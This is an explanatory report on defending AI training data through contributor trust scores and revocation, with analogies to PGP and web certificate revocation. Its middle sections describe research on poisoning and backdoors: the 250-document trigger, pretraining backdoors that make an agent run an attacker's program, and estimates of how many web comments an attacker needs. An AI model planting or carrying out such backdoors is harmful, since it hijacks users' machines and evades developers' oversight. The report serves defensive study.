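# Trust scores and revocation for contributors to AI training data

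## What would revocable trust in training data consist of?

Revocable trust is a proposed defence for the text that AI models learn from. A developer would record who supplied each document, give each supplier a trust score, and withdraw that trust from any supplier who turned out to be malicious. The withdrawal would also apply to models that had already learned from the supplier's documents. Parts of the idea are old. Web browsers, for example, rely on certificates that confirm a website's identity, and the issuer can cancel a certificate early.

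The proposal is meant for a company that releases a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and learns months later that one party planted harmful text in the training data. The company then needs to know what else that party supplied and whether any of it is safe to keep, while people are using a model trained on all of it.

Suppose the model learned from a corpus of 100 million documents, and contributor X supplied 10,000 of them. X wrote 250 of those as poison, to change what the model does, and the other 9,750 are harmless. Poison is 2.5% of X's work and 0.00025% of the corpus. The figure of 250 comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025), in which that many poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites this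 result.

### How text reaches a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next piece of a huge body of general text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, using much smaller datasets such as answers that people have written or rated. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the raw material as a mix of web crawls, code repositories, books, forums, scientific articles, product documentation, machine-generated text and instruction examples written by people.

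Most training data by volume comes from the open web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, according to Graf and colleagues. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067%.

Before a web page enters a corpus, a crawler downloads it, and extraction software keeps the main text and discards menus and similar elements. Filters then drop pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly for quality, and a further step removes duplicates. Graf and colleagues tested how much poisoned text could get through this process in reader comments under articles. They simulated the attack by replacing real comments in archived pages with poisoned text. About 3.4% of the pages they scanned had comments. On those pages, 72% of the planted comments got through extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so an attempt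 on a random page had roughly a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. Across the whole archive, that rate would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

The filters did not distinguish poison from ordinary comments. Ordinary comments got past them 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for poison. This is expected, because the filters test whether text is well-formed English and use no information about who wrote it or why.

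The last step before training matters most for revocation. Software splits the text into tokens, the short fragments that a model reads, and packs them end to end into large files. Common tools discard the author's name at this point, as Xue (2026) shows in *OriginBlame*, which describes a prototype that preserves the name. The packed files still mark where each document begins and ends, but they don't record who wrote it.

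### Poisoning and backdoors

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, defines data poisoning as an attack that introduces malicious data into training sets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. The attacker may want to influence the model's users, for example by making it recommend one company's products over another's. Or the attacker may target the model itself, making it produce harmful answers, or nonsense whenever a certain subject comes up.

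A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the user's request. Ordinary testing is a poor defence because the model behaves normally without the trigger. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a small share of poisoned data can implant a lasting backdoor while the model still does well on harmless test questions.

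Bad text, such as errors and private information, also enters a corpus without any attacker. The survey of vulnerabilities calls this passive contamination, as distinct from active poisoning. Revocable trust mainly concerns active poisoning. Some wrong dates on a website don't make everything else it publishes suspect, but a contributor who planted one backdoor may well have planted another.

Manually checking a random sample of the whole corpus would almost certainly miss X's poisoned documents. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from each type of training data. In the example corpus, a sample of that size has about a 1% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A random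 sample of 100 documents from X's work alone has about a 92% chance of containing at least one. Poisoned documents are 10,000 times more concentrated in X's work than in the whole corpus, and this is the main statistical argument for attaching trust to suppliers. This argument assumes that a reader would recognise a poisoned document, which is far from certain.

### The four parts of a scheme

Any version of revocable trust needs an identity to attach trust to, a score based on evidence, a lasting record of who contributed which documents, and a remedy for models already trained. Several of these exist separately, but each is of limited use without the others.

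Identity comes first because a developer can only distrust something it can recognise when it appears again. A contributor is the person, organisation or program that wrote or planted a document. A source is the unit to which a developer can attach a record or a score, and the Chinese standard gives as examples a domain name, a data provider and an open-source training dataset. Contributors and sources often don't match one to one. The 219,555 Chinese Wikipedia pages that Xue used for testing had 482,543 contributors, all under one domain. In comment spam, one contributor posts across thousands of domains that belong to other people. If X published everything on its own website, the developer can revoke that domain without hurting anyone else. But if X posted in comment sections, revoking the domains would punish their owners, and X could carry on elsewhere.

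Post-training is easier in this respect, because developers often hire or contract the people who write and label the examples. The Chinese standard already requires a provider to assess its annotators and to be able to suspend or revoke their authorisation.

The trust score is the developer's estimate of how far to rely on a source. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the source, from trust, which is one party's belief about that property, and reputation, which is the pooled view of many parties. A trust score is meant to measure trustworthiness, usually through trust and reputation. The paper also finds that existing scoring systems, built for settings such as sensor or vehicle networks, mostly track how participants behave and overlook the quality of the data they share, so developers have few ready-made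 systems to use.

The Chinese standard uses about the simplest score possible, pass or fail. Before collecting from a source, a provider must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider must check again after collection. X would pass both checks on average, since only 2.5% of its documents are bad, even if the checker spotted every bad one. The standard's categories range from inciting subversion of the state to breaching copyright, and a document that teaches a model to respond to a trigger phrase might fit none of them.

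Some security agencies doubt that developers should score websites at all. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" for web-crawled data. It recommends relying on consensus instead. For example, a developer would accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison them all. This may work for widely repeated material, but applied strictly to text it would exclude anything that only one site has published, including much of what makes a corpus valuable.

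Revocable trust would also need a record of where data came from. ETSI assumes that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document the sources of public training data. The recommended minimum is the page's address and the date and time of collection. The wording comes from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Such a record lets a developer check whether a reported page was in the corpus, but the developer can't use it to find X's other comments, because a page address doesn't identify the commenter. The 2024 draft of a companion Chinese standard, the *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, goes somewhat further. It would attach source information to every data sample, including an identity number if the text came from a user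 of the service.

Coarse provenance makes revocation wasteful. In a test with 10,000 Wikipedia records, Xue looked up a contributor who had worked on 99 of them. A developer who knew only that this person was somewhere in the dataset would have had to discard all 10,000, about 101 times as many as necessary. Xue's system also cannot add provenance to a dataset already built without it, so a developer has to start recording provenance before it has any reason to suspect a contributor.

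Only the remedy lacks a close equivalent in older trust systems. Deleting X's documents from storage doesn't change the trained model. The developer can retrain without them, which produces a clean result at great expense, or can use techniques called unlearning to try to make the finished model behave roughly as if it had never been trained on them. The Chinese standard requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. It lists further training and unlearning as possible methods but doesn't specify how well either must work.

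### Prospective and retroactive revocation

Prospective revocation stops future use of a contributor's data. The developer marks X as untrusted and leaves X's data out of the next corpus. This requires a way to identify X and a list of untrusted contributors. It takes almost no work, but the model already in service keeps its backdoor.

Retroactive revocation also undoes past use, to varying degrees. Xue's prototype undoes relatively little. Revoking an author changes a single entry from "false" to "true", after which the system can list every record that traces back to that author. A separate command, purge, deletes those records from the data files. Neither step changes a trained model, so someone still has to use the list for retraining or unlearning. Xue is clear that an exact list is necessary but not sufficient for erasing what a model has learned.

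Deeper kinds of revocation are harder to reverse. If the accusation against X proves false, the developer can restore X's good standing by changing the entry back, but a model already retrained without X's documents stays without them until the next training run. A developer would therefore want stronger evidence for the deeper kinds.

Revocation removes all 10,000 of X's documents because the developer is not sure which 250 were poisoned, and because whoever planted the known poison could have planted more. If the developer were sure, it could delete those 250 and would not need to consider trust. Removing everything also discards 9,750 harmless documents, just under 0.01% of the corpus. That loss is negligible for general web text, but it would matter if X were one of the few suppliers of text in a small language.

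### Where the idea came from, and who uses it

In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM used provenance to defend against poisoning in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They grouped training data by its origin, such as the device or account that sent it, and filtered out the groups that made a model worse. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before; people had used provenance mainly to work out what went wrong after the damage. Their experiments simulated networked devices sending data to small classifiers, a very different setting from training on a corpus of web text.

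The second ancestor is the signed training input. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft proposed that the creators of datasets, software and models sign them cryptographically, so that a developer can detect tampering before training. A signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer is honest, so signature checks would not catch X signing all 250 poisoned documents. Both proposals apply before training and do not address what to do about a model that has already learned from the bad data.

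No developer appears to run all four parts together, at least in public. This is weak evidence about private practice, because the major developers keep the origins of their training data secret, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026). The research literature treats the combination as something still to build. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists trusted sources combined with provenance tracking among directions for future work, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) still describes preventing poisoning at scale as an open challenge because it is hard to verify every source.

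The written requirements of the Chinese standard, in force since November 2025, come closest to a scheme for revocable trust. They include source checks, collection records, revocable authorisation for annotators and a duty to deal with backdoors. But the clause on backdoors does not require the provider to trace a backdoor to the source that planted it, so the requirements do not yet form such a scheme. The NSA guidance advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data themselves to avoid it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

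## How much poisoned text does an attacker need?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training corpus to poison a model. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe because developers train them on more text, and even a small percentage of it is more than an outsider could plausibly write and publish. In the example corpus of 100 million documents, the 0.1% that earlier experiments used would be 100,000 documents.

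The assumption now looks wrong for simple backdoors, which need only about 250 documents. More harmful behaviour seems to need far more documents. In the first experiment to plant a dangerous action in an AI agent through pretraining alone, 250 documents had no effect, and the successful runs used around half a million.

### The 250-document result

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test the assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or double that amount.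 The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions.

Souly and colleagues planted a narrow behaviour, in which the model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. An attacker could use this to make a model useless on a chosen subject, but not to steal anything or help someone build a weapon. The researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Many worse behaviours, such as obeying harmful requests, can only be measured once a model has learned to follow instructions.

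They measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable text is. Gibberish has very high perplexity, and a rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged output. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but were not noticeably better protected. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of a 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

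Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text didn't weaken the poison's effect. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to change what the model has learned about the trigger.

In a separate experiment, the team took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. But when training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Poisoned text may therefore have less effect if a model reads it early in a long training run than if it reads it near the end.

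The same pattern held in post-training. The team trained an existing assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a mix of clean and poisoned examples. The poisoned examples taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. To carry out this attack, someone would need access to the post-training data, perhaps as a contractor who writes examples.

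Souly and colleagues left two large gaps. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, which any commercial assistant goes through, or whether complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents than simple ones.

### Planting a harmful action

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both gaps. The attack targeted an agent that runs commands on its user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, which could give the attacker control of the machine. The attacker could also replace the program later without changing the model again.

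The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: training on example conversations, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The simulated attacker could influence only the pretraining data.

The team tried two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was an odd string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up on that company's own computers without the attacker doing anything more.

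| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

These success rates are averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training. In the columns for 32 tries, a test request counts as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. This measure is generous, but it is reasonable for an agent with many users, since the attacker may need only one success. On a single try, the largest model issued the command about half the time.

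Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the example conversations, 91.3% after the preference training and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The poison also didn't show up in standard tests of ability, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples after post-training.

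The rise with model size is worrying because the leading commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. Their individual figures are also rough. For example, the three runs behind the 51.9% average ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

A poison rate of 0.1% here means about half a million short documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model output gibberish. Contributor X, with 10,000 documents in total, could not have supplied that many.

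Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of test requests over 32 tries. This was a single training run with the rare trigger, so it should be compared with the 20.0% that the same set-up reached at the full dose, not the 92.7% in the table. The rate was lower, at 0.8%, in a run with 50,000 documents, so chance clearly plays a large part at this level. The same requests without the trigger never produced the command. With 250 documents, the attack failed in every model they tried, including a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary trigger.

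The near-constant number therefore holds for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody yet knows the minimum number for harmful actions, or whether it stays constant as models grow. An amount of poisoned text that fails in a model with 4 billion parameters might succeed in a much larger one.

### Can theory predict the number?

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how damage grows with the poisoned share of a corpus. By damage they mean a general loss of quality, which they measured as the relative increase in the model's perplexity on clean text. In their own training runs it roughly followed a power law:

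Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the damage, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a model's training responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, a would normally equal 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and the theory is an attempt to explain why.

Halder and colleagues built a simplified learner whose data includes rare but highly informative examples. The learner limits how much any one example can influence it. A higher limit preserves more of the information in the rare examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence. The best limit depends on how much poison there is, and this trade-off produces fractional exponents.

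The exponent also depends on how much data the learner has relative to the number of things it must learn. Let q be a measure of how rare extreme examples are, with higher values meaning rarer. When data is scarce, a = q/(q + 2), and when it is plentiful, a = 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth with scarce data and to a hundredth with plentiful data. With scarce data, a single poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones relevant to the same point.

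The theory concerns a model's general quality, so it neither supports nor refutes the near-constant number for backdoors. As the agent experiment showed, a backdoor can work almost perfectly in a model whose general quality has not changed. Halder and colleagues also used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies, and they warn that the pattern may not extend to very small shares. Their work is still a reason to distrust simple extrapolation, because the fitted exponent in their training runs changed with model size and training length. A curve fitted to one model may therefore not hold for another, even for this simpler kind of damage.

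### Getting the text into the corpus

An attacker also has to get the documents past the crawler and the filters. Graf and colleagues estimate that a poisoned comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of success.

Three filters removed most of the planted comments that survived extraction. About 28.8% of the pages passed basic rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality check.

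To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try to comment on roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Only 3.4% of pages have comments, so about 6,500 of these attempts would leave a comment. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages, and consider this feasible with automated commenting software.

The real number could well be higher. The simulation did not account for live websites that block automated comments, and it used only one openly published set of filters. The figure of 250 also comes from Souly and colleagues' tests with whole documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. By a rough conversion from words to tokens, 250 comments contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents, and neither study tested whether so little would be enough.

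Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as one product being better than another. Rewriting therefore defends best against gibberish poison, the only kind for which 250 documents are known to be enough.

Planted claims have a different weakness: they fade. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred that company. In the largest model, a poison rate of 0.1% raised this figure by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining. Clean training on chat and safety examples reduced the increase to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the increase fell from 18.6 points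 to 7.4. When the poison had no labels marking question and answer, and so looked more like an ordinary comment, the effect in the largest model disappeared.

The planted preference faded more in larger models, while the agent backdoor grew stronger. The trigger probably explains much of the difference. A preference between two companies can show up in ordinary conversation, which post-training changes directly. Clean post-training data doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger, so it does little to remove the model's response to it. No experiment has compared the two kinds of poison in the same models. For now, a developer who discovers planted opinions should check whether the finished model still expresses them before paying to remove them.

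### Who has a motive?

The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the 250-document study, notes that almost anyone can create poisoned text. Several groups already have reasons to create it.

States may want to influence what chatbots tell people. An audit in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl contained pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab is almost certain that the network aims to shape language models' answers. The pages' presence in the archive doesn't establish that they changed any model, since developers may filter them out.

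Some activists poison data openly. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty computer code that they can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. The project says on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism, which also repeats a report that its members work for major US AI companies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about data poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. Many artists object specifically to companies training on their work, and some use a tool called Nightshade to alter their images subtly so that AI systems learn the wrong things from them, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

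Companies could profit from poisoning training data to bias a model's recommendations, and criminals could profit from making agents run their programs. But many attackers have quicker methods. Misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries can draw on current web pages, so attackers who target them don't have to wait for a new model to be trained.

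There is also little public evidence of serious harm from hidden backdoors. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to early August 2026 for a scenario in which someone plants a dormant behaviour in many agents and later triggers it to cause widespread destruction. Each part of this scenario had appeared separately, in experiments or in real incidents, but Matsuoka found no documented case of the whole sequence.

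Activists who poison data openly are probably the easiest attackers for a trust scheme to handle. They announce what they are doing, and a website owner who hides poisoned links has chosen to take part, so it is fair to distrust the whole site. A covert attacker, by contrast, has a strong incentive to publish good material alongside the poison.

### What a trust scheme would have to notice

A random sample of 100 documents would probably catch X, but only because X supplied few other documents. If X had supplied a million, the same 250 poisoned documents would be 0.025% of the total, and the developer would need to sample about 10,000 for the same chance of catching X. An attacker can therefore make poisoned documents harder to find by contributing more good ones.

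The reader would also have to recognise the poison. Gibberish is easy to spot, but the successful poison in the agent experiment read like routine technical writing. Hu and colleagues also tried a more conspicuous design, which succeeded only 3.2% of the time with the ordinary trigger in the largest model, compared with 92.7% for the harmless-looking version. Poisoned comments are even harder to notice from a source's record, because each website may hold only one.

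A score based on the average quality of a contributor's work would barely change in response to a small amount of poisoned text, so one confirmed case of deliberate poisoning has to count for far more than its share of the contributor's output.

Limiting how much an unproven contributor can supply would help against attacks that need half a million documents. It would do much less against those that need 250, especially if the developer sets the limit as a percentage. In a corpus of 100 million documents, a limit of 0.01% per contributor still allows 10,000 documents, 40 times as many as the gibberish attack required.

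## How do PGP and web certificates withdraw trust?

PGP and web certificates both help people check whether a cryptographic key belongs to the person or website it names. PGP users each decide whom to trust to vouch for keys, while browser makers make that decision for web users. In both systems, withdrawing trust has proved harder than granting it.

### PGP's web of trust

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991 as a program for encrypting and signing messages. GnuPG is a free program that follows the same standard, OpenPGP.

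Each user creates a pair of keys. The user keeps the private key secret and makes signatures with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures and encrypt messages to the owner. But anyone can create a key and label it "Bob", so a person who wants to write to Bob must first find out which key is his.

According to GnuPG's wiki, the simplest way to check that a key belongs to Bob is to meet him and write down the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it. If that is impractical, a mutual friend, Alice, can meet Bob and sign his key to vouch that it is his. Someone who already has Alice's key and trusts her judgement can then accept Bob's key without meeting him. The network of such signatures is called the web of trust.

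GnuPG distinguishes validity, the belief that a key belongs to the person it names, from owner trust, the belief that this person checks carefully before signing other people's keys. A user might be certain that a key is Alice's but also know that she signs other people's keys without checking who owns them. Her key is then valid, but the user should ignore her signatures on other keys.

Users set owner trust by hand, at levels that include marginal and full. By default, GnuPG accepts a key if the user, one fully trusted person, or three marginally trusted people have signed it. *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option*, a feature request for the rival program Sequoia, lists these defaults and a limit of five links in a chain of signatures. According to the GnuPG handbook page *marginals-needed*, a signature counts only if the key that made it is valid.

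Neither judgement has anything to do with whether Bob's messages are true.

### What happens when a voucher is revoked

Suppose Dana has checked and signed the keys of Alice, Ben and Carol, and marginally trusts each of them to vouch for other people's keys. All three have signed Erin's key. Dana fully trusts Erin to vouch for keys, and Erin has signed Frank's key.

Then a thief steals Ben's private key. Ben publishes a revocation, a signed statement that nobody should rely on his key any more. Once Dana's copy of GnuPG receives the revocation, it no longer counts Ben's signature on Erin's key.

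| Key | Before the revocation | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's | Valid: Dana signed it | Revoked |
| Erin's | Valid: three marginal signatures | Not valid: two marginal signatures |
| Frank's | Valid: one full signature | Not valid: Erin's key is no longer valid |

Erin and Frank did nothing wrong, and their keys are still genuine, but Dana no longer has enough evidence that they are. She can fix this by checking Erin's key fingerprint herself. A fourth marginal signature on Erin's key would have prevented the problem.

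Only Ben, or someone he appointed in advance, can revoke his key. This works if the key is stolen, because Ben wants people to stop using it. It doesn't work if Ben is dishonest, just as Contributor X, who planted 250 poisoned documents on purpose, would be unlikely to revoke itself. OpenPGP has no standard way to announce that someone vouches dishonestly, so Dana and every other user who relies on Ben would each have to lower their own trust in him.

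The OpenPGP standard also lets the owner give a reason for revoking a key. If someone stole the key, every signature made with it is suspect, because a thief can backdate new signatures. This is close to retroactive revocation. If the owner merely retired the key, its earlier signatures remain good, which is close to prospective revocation.

The first case happened to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in 2011. Until that September, a single key automatically signed every release. Intruders then broke into kernel.org, which distributes the kernel, and almost certainly obtained the key. According to *Linux kernel releases PGP signatures*, the site's operators revoked it, cross-checked the old releases and signed them again with a new key made for that purpose. They then destroyed the new private key so that nobody could sign anything else with it. A developer could similarly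 distrust X and readmit any of its 10,000 documents that passed an individual check, but only if the check could detect the poison.

### Low uptake and the 2019 flooding

GnuPG's wiki gives two reasons why the web of trust never caught on with the general public. First, most people don't want to keep a list of how far they trust each acquaintance's signatures, and without one GnuPG accepts only keys they have signed themselves. Second, even users who keep a list tend to include only people they know, so in practice the web extends only to friends of friends.

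A revocation also has to reach the people who hold copies of the key. For many years it travelled mainly through keyservers, public directories that copied every addition to one another. Users had to fetch updates from them, and many didn't. In 2019, someone suggested that an attack on the keyservers could disrupt kernel development. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who runs much of the kernel project's infrastructure, doubted it in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (Ryabitsev, 2019), because he didn't think anyone on the kernel side refreshed their keys from the servers. Not refreshing keys protected these developers from the attack, but it would also have kept revocations from reaching them.

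In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers attached vast numbers of bogus signatures to the keys of two well-known OpenPGP contributors, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. They could do this because anyone could sign anyone else's key, and the keyservers stored every signature and deleted nothing. In *SKS Keyserver network attack*, Hansen warned that importing one of these keys would very likely break a user's OpenPGP installation in ways that were hard to diagnose.

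This kind of attack had happened before. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor, writing as dkg, recalled an earlier case in which someone had added about 5,000 signatures to the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author. But the scale in 2019 appeared unprecedented. In PortSwigger's *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust*, Hansen says the design seemed sound in the early 1990s, but its problems had been known for well over a decade.

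*Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git* (Ryabitsev, 2019) describes how the bogus signatures made people avoid the keyservers. Owners stopped sending in updates, which include revocations, so the stored keys went stale. The signatures did not make anyone accept a false key. Many operators had already shut down their servers because a directory that cannot delete anything cannot comply with European privacy law. A newer keyserver, keys.openpgp.org, avoids flooding by removing all signatures that other people have made on a key, but this also removes the web of trust.

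### Debian and the Linux kernel in 2026

In December 2025 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything actually used PGP's web of trust, which he called the "cobweb of trust". Another subscriber suggested Debian, the volunteer-run operating system, and Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel. Both projects still use it, though each now also has a centrally maintained list of keys.

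Debian normally requires at least two existing members to have signed an applicant's key, or one for the more limited role of Debian Maintainer. Debian's *Key consistency checks* also allow members to endorse a key instead of signing it, and allow pseudonyms in some cases.

The project's keyring, its list of accepted keys, had a new release roughly every month from March to June 2026, but updates reach users unevenly. In July 2026, Debian's package tracker still showed a keyring from December 2022 for the previous stable version of Debian. Someone who relied on that package alone would have missed three and a half years of revocations.

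The kernel developers replaced the keyservers with a repository of keys that Ryabitsev maintains. According to *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, kernel.org's own documentation, a new key needs at least one signature from a key already in the repository, so that every key has a chain of signatures leading to Linus Torvalds, the head maintainer. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* gives the number as two. The repository leaves out signatures from keys that are not in it, which blocks the method the flooders used. Its change log, in *Kernel developers PGP keys*, shows frequent additions and updates. The maintainers have also been removing signatures that depend on SHA-1, an outdated method that attackers can now defeat.

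Kernel.org updates the repository weekly, and developers can install a script that fetches changes every night. A revocation may take about a week to reach a developer who runs the script, and may never reach one who doesn't. The script checks that a trusted developer has signed the latest version of the repository before it makes any changes. Ryabitsev wanted the developers themselves to remain the source of trust, since intruders had once broken into kernel.org.

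Even within this community, the web of trust is hard to use. Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* says that "very few people understand" how it works and recommends combining it with a simpler method, trust on first use. With this method, the program accepts the first key it receives for a person and gives a warning if a different one appears later.

The kernel's present system may be replaced. In the October 2026 conference talk *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) described it as neither scalable nor private. They proposed credentials that would let developers prove they are real people without revealing more. LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation group behind this work, says the privacy problem arises because a web of trust is useful only if everyone can see who has vouched for whom. It also thinks the manual effort is justified for the kernel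 but hard to justify for hundreds of other projects.

Contributors to a training corpus are far more numerous and mostly anonymous. A web of trust might suit the contractors who write post-training examples, but it is not realistic for the open web.

### How browsers check certificates

When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate. This is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain. The browser accepts signatures from authorities that its maker has approved. Users don't have to judge anyone's trustworthiness, so billions of people can use the system without knowing about it.

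An authority may need to cancel a certificate before it expires, for example if someone steals the site's private key. The original method was the certificate revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of cancelled certificates. These lists can contain thousands of entries that a browser checking one website doesn't need. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), introduced in 1999, lets the browser query the authority about a single certificate instead.

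When a certificate authority didn't respond to a revocation check, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, a policy known as soft-fail. If they had refused the connection, a fault at one authority could have made all of its customers' websites unreachable.

Soft-fail gives little protection against the attacker it is meant to stop. In 2012, Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker normally has to intercept traffic between the user and the real website, perhaps by controlling a Wi-Fi network. That attacker can usually block the OCSP request too, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the stolen certificate.

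In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu and colleagues (2015) found that about 8% of the unexpired certificates they studied had been revoked. This share was unusually high, largely because of Heartbleed, a software flaw discovered in 2014 that could expose websites' private keys. They also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The mobile browsers never checked for revocation. No browser, in its default settings, both checked every certificate properly and refused the connection when it couldn't find out whether a certificate had been revoked.

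Chrome had its own short list of revocations, which Google sent to every copy of the browser. Liu and colleagues found that the list covered only 0.35% of all revocations. This low coverage was partly deliberate, because Google meant the list for emergencies, but it left an ordinary website with a stolen key largely unprotected. Certificate authorities were revoking large numbers of certificates, but much of the software that should have rejected them did not receive that information.

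### Pushed lists and short lifetimes

The industry has since moved away from asking the authority at each visit. The security researcher Scott Helme had argued since 2017 that revocation checking was broken. In *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, he expected the decision to have a large effect because Let's Encrypt issues more certificates than any other authority.

Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because the authority can see from each OCSP request which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting.

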